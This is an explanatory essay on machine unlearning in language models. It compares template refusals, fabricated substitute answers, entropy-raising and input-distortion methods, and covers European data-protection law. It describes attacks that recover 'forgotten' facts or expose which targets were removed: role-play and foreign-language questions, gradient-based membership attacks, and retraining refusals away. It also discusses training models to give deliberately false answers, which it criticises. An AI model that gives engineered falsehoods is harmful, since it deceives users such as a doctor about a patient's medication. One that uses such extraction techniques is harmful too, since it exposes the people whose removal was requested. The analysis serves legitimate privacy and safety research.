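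By this strict standard, the original Llama model contained 95% of the facts, and 3% remained after JensUn++ removed the topics one at a time. Adversarial questions, which used devices such as role-play, French and Spanish, didn't raise that figure. For the other two models, the figure was 3% without adversarial questions and 4% with them. When the developers removed all four topics at once, between 0% and 10% of the facts remained, or up to 12% with adversarial questions.

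Training on partial answers made much of the difference. When Peleg and colleagues placed the refusal only directly after the question, 48% of the Challenger facts still came out. The training loss had by then fallen below one in a million, which would have suggested to a developer that the unlearning was complete.

One revealing reply is good evidence that a fact remains, unless the model guessed it, but even a long run of refusals is weaker evidence that the fact has gone. These questions all call for a written reply, and JensUn++ trains the model to refuse at several points within a reply. A model that refused reliably at those points could pass every test and still recognise the answer on a list, as Proud and Fram's models did.

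Peleg and colleagues also trained the models further on the retained questions, which don't contain the forgotten facts. The share of known facts rose from 8% to 11% for Llama and from 10% to 12% for Qwen. For Ministral it rose from 0% to 23%, so the model with the perfect score had probably kept traces of many facts that no question had elicited. Some of the recovered answers may be lucky guesses, since the models get dozens of chances at each fact. Models retrained without these facts would show how many lucky guesses to expect, but the facts come from the models' original training, which nobody has repeated without them.

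## Replies designed not to stand out, and the objection that they mislead

A reply conceals what the developer removed only if it looks like a reply to any other question. Au and colleagues call this goal behavioural indistinguishability, meaning that someone who sees only the model's outputs should not be able to tell reliably whether a question falls inside or outside the forget set. They left building such a defence to others. Four existing approaches come closer to this goal than a template refusal does. A developer can train the model on substitute answers, make its predictions more uncertain, distort the question before the model processes it, or reuse the refusals that the model already gives when it lacks an answer. The first three tend to produce false statements.

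Making a model resemble a retrained one is a slightly different goal from making its replies not stand out. An assistant retrained without Jane Roe's notes could give the other patients' medicines but not hers. Her neighbour would notice nothing if it gave a made-up medicine for her, but might well notice if its reply was that it had no record of her treatment while it listed everybody else's. Imitating a retrained model therefore hides the target only as well as retraining would.

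### Varying or widening the refusals

The easiest defence is to reword the refusals. Au and colleagues doubt this would work, because their program scores both meaning and wording, and its list of phrases already covers claims of inability, ignorance or gaps in training, as well as hedging and evasion.

In the example with 223 authors, the model declined 95% of questions about the forgotten author and 3% of questions about the others. Suppose new wordings make the program miss one refusal in five. It then detects refusals to 76% and 2.4% of the questions. The ratio is still 31.7, so each detected refusal is as strong evidence as before. But the program now mistakes some refusals for answers, so an apparent answer divides the odds that the author was forgotten by only about 4 instead of 19, and the outsider has to ask a few more questions. Varied wording does help against someone who has noticed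 a single telltale sentence.

Refusing more widely makes the model less useful, and Au and colleagues point out that an outsider may still find a boundary around the affected region. The developer could also have the model refuse only some of the forgotten questions, but the model can't give the true answers to the rest, so it must give some other reply.

### Substitute answers

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, trained Llama-2-7B to continue text as if it had never encountered the Harry Potter books. For every word, they wanted a generic prediction, meaning the one an uninformed model would make. Lowering the probability of the correct words would not have achieved this. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a model that no longer predicts "Ron" would predict "Hermione" instead. After "Hello. My name is", lowering the probability of "Harry" would mostly make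 the model worse at completing ordinary introductions.

They combined two ways to get it. One starts by training a copy of the model further on the books, so that it becomes even more inclined to bring up Harry Potter. The words whose scores rise in this "reinforced" copy are the ones tied to the books, and the method marks them down:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

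Here $v$ is the list of scores for every possible next word, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As an invented example, suppose the original model gives "Ron" 10, "Hermione" 9.5 and "his" 6 after "Harry went back to class where he saw". The reinforced copy gives them 14, 13 and 6. If $\alpha$ is 2, the generic scores are 2, 2.5 and 6, and the model learns to continue with "his".

The other way uses a dictionary. GPT-4 read passages from the books and supplied ordinary replacements for about 1,500 distinctive terms, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. Eldan and Russinovich ran the text with these replacements through the original model and used its predictions as training targets for the unaltered text. A user could reverse a simple swap of names inside the model and recover the story, so they didn't use one. The dictionary also produced sentences in which Harry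 introduces himself as Jon, so they left repeated names out of the loss.

The unlearning took about one hour of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the model's original training. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability that the next word would be "magic" fell from 22% to zero, and the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter is, the new model described him as a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich considered retraining impractical and compared their model with the original, so how closely it matches a retrained model has not been measured. Mou and colleagues suggest this material for future tests of their membership attack but did not include it in their own tests.

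Some of the replies stand out more than a refusal would. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reproduces one reply stating that Rowling did not write the series and another stating that no such series exists. A model retrained without the novels would still have been trained on encyclopaedias and reviews that discuss them, so its replies would be very unlikely to deny that they exist. An invented answer hides the removal well only when the person asking can't easily check it.

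TOFU's fictitious authors suit the approach better. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked the model itself to write five plausible but false answers to each forget-set question. For Evelyn Desmet these might say that she was born in Antwerp, Ghent, Lille, Vienna or Lyon. Training uses a DPO loss with a substitute $y_a$ in the place where refusal training has "I don't know", plus the usual retain loss:

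$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y_a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_a,\,y\mid x)\big]+w_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The true answer $y$ remains the rejected reply. When Mekala and colleagues rewarded the substitutes without penalising $y$, forget quality was only about $2.5\times10^{-12}$, so learning a new answer had not removed the old one.

Because TOFU's forget quality doesn't measure what the model writes, they added a test of the replies. A classifier scores how likely each reply is not to be gibberish, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which forget quality also uses, compares these scores with the retain model's. The table shows results for the largest forget set. The last column shows GPT-4o mini's judgments of whether replies about forgotten authors made sense and fitted the question.

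| Method | Forget quality | Match in text quality | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.0 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.68 | $1.5\times10^{-13}$ | 0.20 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Retain model | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

All three methods pass the conventional test, but only AltPO passes the new one. The new test is sensitive to any difference between the two sets of scores, so a model may fail it because its refusals all resemble one another, even if they are readable.

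AltPO's replies still contain traces. The model occasionally altered the name of the person in the question, which is why its last score is below 1. Its confidence is also unusual. Mekala and colleagues used several substitutes per question so that the model would not become sure of any one falsehood, and they measured the probability that it assigned to its own replies:

| Substitutes per question | Forget quality | Confidence in own replies |
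|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Retain model | 1 | 0.89 |

With five substitutes, the model matches the retain model best on forget quality but is noticeably less confident. Someone who can see its probabilities might use that difference to detect the unlearning. If the service samples its replies at random, someone might also detect it by asking the same question repeatedly and getting Antwerp, Ghent and Lyon. Mekala and colleagues' main experiments don't include a membership inference attack, so it is unclear how well either method would work.

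Mou and colleagues provide the closest evidence on detection, though they used a different kind of unlearning, after which their models gave plausible wrong answers. GPT-4 did barely better than guessing when it tried to identify the unlearned question from the replies, but an attack using the model's gradients identified it almost every time. Without a short list of candidates, the gradient attack first picked the three most suspicious public figures and then ranked the questions about them. It put the right question first, out of 2,878, for 90% of 30 models. Plausible replies can therefore protect a target from people who use a model through a website, but perhaps not from people who download its weights.

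### More uncertain predictions

Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid both the old answer and a confident new one. They consider a retrained language model a poor target, because nobody can predict how it would reply and because it may hallucinate. Their alternative is to maximise the entropy of each next-word prediction on the forget set:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{|V|}p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary $V$ is equally likely. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so each would have a probability of about 0.003%. This target is precise and requires no knowledge of the missing data or of the retrained model. But a model that reached it would produce random words, which are at least as conspicuous as "I don't know".

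*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) proposes raising entropy only among the $K$ likeliest next tokens, since the thousands of unlikely ones hardly affect what the model writes. Suppose that after "Evelyn Desmet was born in" the top five candidates are Brussels at 90% and Antwerp, Ghent, Paris and Lyon at a few per cent each. Ideally, training moves all five to 20%, so the reply is fluent and usually wrong. But the right answer is still among the five, and an outsider could collect the candidates by asking many times.

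Neither version aims to match a retrained model, which is why Yoon and colleagues class entropy methods as obfuscation. The confidence figures above support this classification, since TOFU's retain model assigned 89% confidence to replies about authors absent from its training data. A model with nearly flat predictions would look odd to anyone who can see the probabilities. Mou and colleagues nevertheless recommend entropy-based unlearning as a possible defence. They reason that a classifier that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right, so unlearning should aim to make it uncertain. They didn't test this defence against their own attack.

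Training a model for high entropy also doesn't make it say that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues grouped this method with others that scramble a model's internal features, and found that models trained with these methods seldom refused to answer, even when strongly reminded that they could.

### Distorted questions

Liu and colleagues' method, ECO, distorts the questions that its classifier picks out. A model processes each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and ECO changes only the first number in each list. The developer has to choose how much to change it. If the change is too small, the model still gives the old answer, and if it is too large, the reply may be nonsense.

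To set the strength $\sigma$, Liu and colleagues estimate how a retrained model would score on several measures, such as overlap with the correct answer, and calculate the average gap $d$ between those scores and ECO's. They try a slightly higher and a slightly lower strength and move towards the smaller gap:

$$\sigma_{k+1}=\sigma_k-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

For example, suppose the current strength is 10 and $\mu$ is 1. If the gap is 0.10 at strength 11 and 0.16 at strength 9, the fraction is $-0.03$, and with a step size $\eta$ of 10 the new strength is 10.3. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works even for very large models. Liu and colleagues applied it to 100 models with up to 236 billion weights.

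Of the four approaches, ECO is the most explicit about trying to resemble a retrained model, and its overlap score on TOFU was 78% of the retrained model's. The developer has to set the scores it aims for. For multiple-choice tests, the target can be the score expected from random guessing, but for open questions about a real person there may be no good estimate.

Because ECO doesn't alter the weights, gradients in the main model should contain no trace of the removal, but the classifier could reveal what was removed. For people and copyrighted works, Liu and colleagues trained it on the entire forget set, so anyone who obtained it could type in names and see which ones it flags. The researchers assume that users have access to the model only through a chat window or programming interface, so ECO would be a poor choice for a model that people can download.

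### Refusals borrowed from ordinary ignorance

Refusals can also be honest in tone and still be designed not to stand out. LUNAR and JensUn++ build on refusals that the original model already gives, so the wording may be indistinguishable from ordinary ignorance. But the model still declines the kinds of questions about a removed person that it answers about everyone else, and wording alone can't hide that.

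This approach comes closest to a retrained model when the original model normally replies that it doesn't recognize unfamiliar names, since a retrained copy would do the same. The borrowed refusal fits badly if the model normally guesses, as TOFU's retain model does. The approach also failed a direct test, in which Au and colleagues' search found every target in models unlearned with LUNAR once it used well-chosen questions.

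Au and colleagues see the problem as more general than unlearning. Developers often train a model to behave differently on selected inputs, and whenever the difference is visible, someone may be able to work out which inputs were selected. They call this steering-target discovery. Their search may fail, however, against a method that leaves no visible sign in the text, as might be the case with fluent substitute answers.

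### The case for plain refusals

Suppose the hospital hides Jane Roe's HIV treatment by training its assistant to name a common blood-pressure tablet instead. Before prescribing a new drug, a doctor asks the assistant what Roe takes. A refusal would have sent the doctor to her notes, but the doctor has no reason to doubt this reply, because the hospital chose it to look ordinary. If the new drug interacts badly with her HIV medication, Roe may be seriously harmed.

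A substitute answer protects the target only if people believe it, so an answer that fools an attacker also deceives honest users. Better engineering makes this problem worse because the false answers become more convincing. Developers want to prevent ordinary hallucinations, but they choose these false statements and train the model to give them. The statements may also be about someone who asked only to be left out.

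Gu and colleagues make this objection part of their definition of honest unlearning. By their definition, a model is dishonest if it reconstructs the forgotten facts, fabricates replacements, or claims ignorance but stops doing so when a user rephrases the question. They cite Eldan and Russinovich's method as an example of fabrication, and judge that for a user, "fabricated substitutes are more misleading than explicit uncertainty". Peleg and colleagues object on ethical and legal grounds to any method that leaves the reply uncontrolled, so they built JensUn++ around a refusal.

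Mekala and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. Since several substitutes leave the model unsure, a service could withhold answers in which the model has little confidence. That would stop the misinformation, but the user would see no answer about Evelyn Desmet and full answers about her peers, which is the signal the substitutes were meant to remove. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether a model should say "I don't know" or behave like a retrained one, and suggest that developers adjust this behavior after the forgetting.

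Refusals can be dishonest too. "I don't know" is false if the model still contains the answer, which is why Gu and colleagues require real forgetting first. "I've been asked not to discuss that" is true, but it shows the outsider which topic was targeted for removal. Honesty and concealment conflict least in a model that readily admits ignorance no matter whom the question is about, because "I don't know" can then be both accurate and unremarkable.

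### Accuracy and erasure in European law

False statements about real people have already led to complaints. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years, but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Nobody had trained ChatGPT to say this, whereas a developer who uses substitute answers would be deliberately adding false statements about named people, even if the statements were harmless.

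Noyb relied on the GDPR's accuracy principle in Article 5, which requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are not. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure. A made-up birthplace or prescription for a real person seems hard to reconcile with these rules, although the fictional authors in TOFU don't raise this problem. A refusal avoids the inaccuracy but may not count as erasure. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after it began searching the web, but noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model.

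Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, a model trained on personal data can be considered anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. The EDPB expects regulators to consider membership inference, among other attacks, when they judge a developer's testing. It also mentions unlearning as a way to respond to complaints that a model has memorised someone's data. In some cases, a regulator may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully.

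The Opinion concerns whether someone's data were used in training, which is different from whether they are in the forget set. But the fact that Jane Roe is in the forget set is arguably also personal data about her health, so a removal that exposes this fact could harm the person whose rights it was meant to serve.

### Resemblance or control

The argument about replies stems from a disagreement over the purpose of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues judge unlearning by how closely the result resembles a retrained model. By that standard, substitute answers are a form of knowledge editing, and ECO is an intervention at the time of use. They accept that a retrained model may hallucinate, which they see as an expected result of having less information. In their view, a developer who wants the model to abstain instead is making a policy choice and should say so.

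Their best argument concerns abilities rather than facts. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission. The company later "unlearns" the solutions, and the model refuses to reproduce them. If the model is still better at mathematics than it would have been without them, the company has kept most of what it took. No test of replies to the original questions would reveal this, but a comparison with a model retrained without the solutions could.

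Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, take the opposite side. They argue that people should prefer a model that trained on their data but is guaranteed not to reveal it over one that never trained on their data but may still reveal private information about them. They also give three reasons to distrust resemblance to a retrained model.

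One of Yoon and colleagues' arguments is that similar weights don't ensure similar behaviour. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers, changing the weights by at most 2% overall, accuracy fell by between 12 and 82 percentage points. This is a good argument against methods that merely bring two sets of weights close together. It doesn't refute the formal definition they quote, which requires any collection of possible models to be almost equally likely to result from unlearning and from retraining. Because a model's weights determine how it replies, its replies must then be almost equally likely too. Yoon and colleagues also allow behaviour to be compared directly.

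Another reason is that a company could forge the evidence. Earlier work showed that, under certain conditions, two different datasets can produce the same sequence of weight updates. A company that trained on someone's data could therefore present a training log that doesn't include that data. This weakens one kind of proof that unlearning happened, but it doesn't show that removing the data's influence is the wrong aim.

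The third reason is the strongest, because it would apply even to perfect retraining. A retrained model can still do what the person complained about. Alkhatib and colleagues got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from an image generator whose developers had trained it only on openly licensed images. Somebody whose character appears in such pictures has a grievance, but there is nothing to unlearn. Yoon and colleagues would accept these facts but answer that a model may keep what it learned from authorised data.

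In place of resemblance, Alkhatib and colleagues propose two numbers that anyone can read. A grader marks each reply, and $a$ is 1 if the mark reaches a set threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The model must satisfy

$$\Pr_{D_r}[a=1]\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad \Pr_{D_f}[a=0]\ge\beta.$$

If the mark is for correctness, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the model has to answer at least 95% of retained questions correctly and fail on at least 99% of forgotten ones. The mark needs to be chosen carefully, because if it were given for harmless replies, as some of their examples suggest, the second condition would require harmful replies on the forget set.

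A template refusal always meets the second condition, since "I don't know" is never the correct answer, so the definition alone does not prevent target leakage. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that a fixed reply would make forgotten inputs easy to identify, and they suggest treating membership as a further risk with its own limit. That limit would cover only the attack the developer used to measure the risk, and a better attack might exceed it. The guarantees also assume that users' questions resemble the test questions, but questions from someone searching systematically for refusals would not. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to statistical methods that tolerate some mismatch.

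They also concede that data protection law governs how companies process data, so a promise about a model's outputs may not satisfy it. They reply that unlearning has purposes beyond the GDPR, and that separate work should make sure nobody can reconstruct training data from the weights.

### Which aim suits which request

Jane Roe needs the assistant to hide the answer, hide the removal and say nothing false about her health. Her case is easier than most, because the hospital can go back to the model it started from and fine-tune it again without her notes, as with TOFU's retain model. This removes the influence of her notes with far less compute than full retraining. The assistant could still invent a treatment, or its replies could stand out when it has nothing to say about her. A rule for all patients would help with both problems. For instance, the assistant could discuss medication only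 with staff who have access to the patient's record. This rule reveals nothing about Jane Roe in particular, and doctors can still use the assistant.

Someone whose details were in a large model's original training data has fewer options, since no company will retrain such a model for one request. The realistic aim is then to control what the model outputs, and a general policy on private details is safer than a refusal that applies only to one person's name. If the facts are still on public websites, the policy can't make them secret, and a conspicuous refusal could draw attention to something that few people had looked up.

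A copyright holder usually has no reason to hide a removal request. The New York Times sued publicly, so a refusal to reproduce its articles reveals nothing new. Invented text could do more damage, because readers might attribute it to the newspaper. If the complaint is that the model recites articles, limits on its output are enough, and the model can still discuss the same events from other sources. If the complaint is that the company had no right to train on the articles, the argument about mathematical solutions applies. Only a comparison with a model trained without the articles would show how much the company gained from them.

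Target leakage matters least for hazardous knowledge, because developers often announce the removal and the questions used to test it are published. A plain refusal is acceptable, and an invented answer could endanger someone with a legitimate reason to ask, such as a laboratory worker checking a safety precaution. Matching a model retrained without the hazardous material is a poor aim, because a capable model might still work out the dangerous steps from the ordinary chemistry and biology left in its training data. The removal should be judged by whether people can still get the information, including people who have the weights and can train the refusals away. Concealment could still have some value within a single procedure, because a model that discusses nine steps and refuses the tenth shows the user which one to look up elsewhere.
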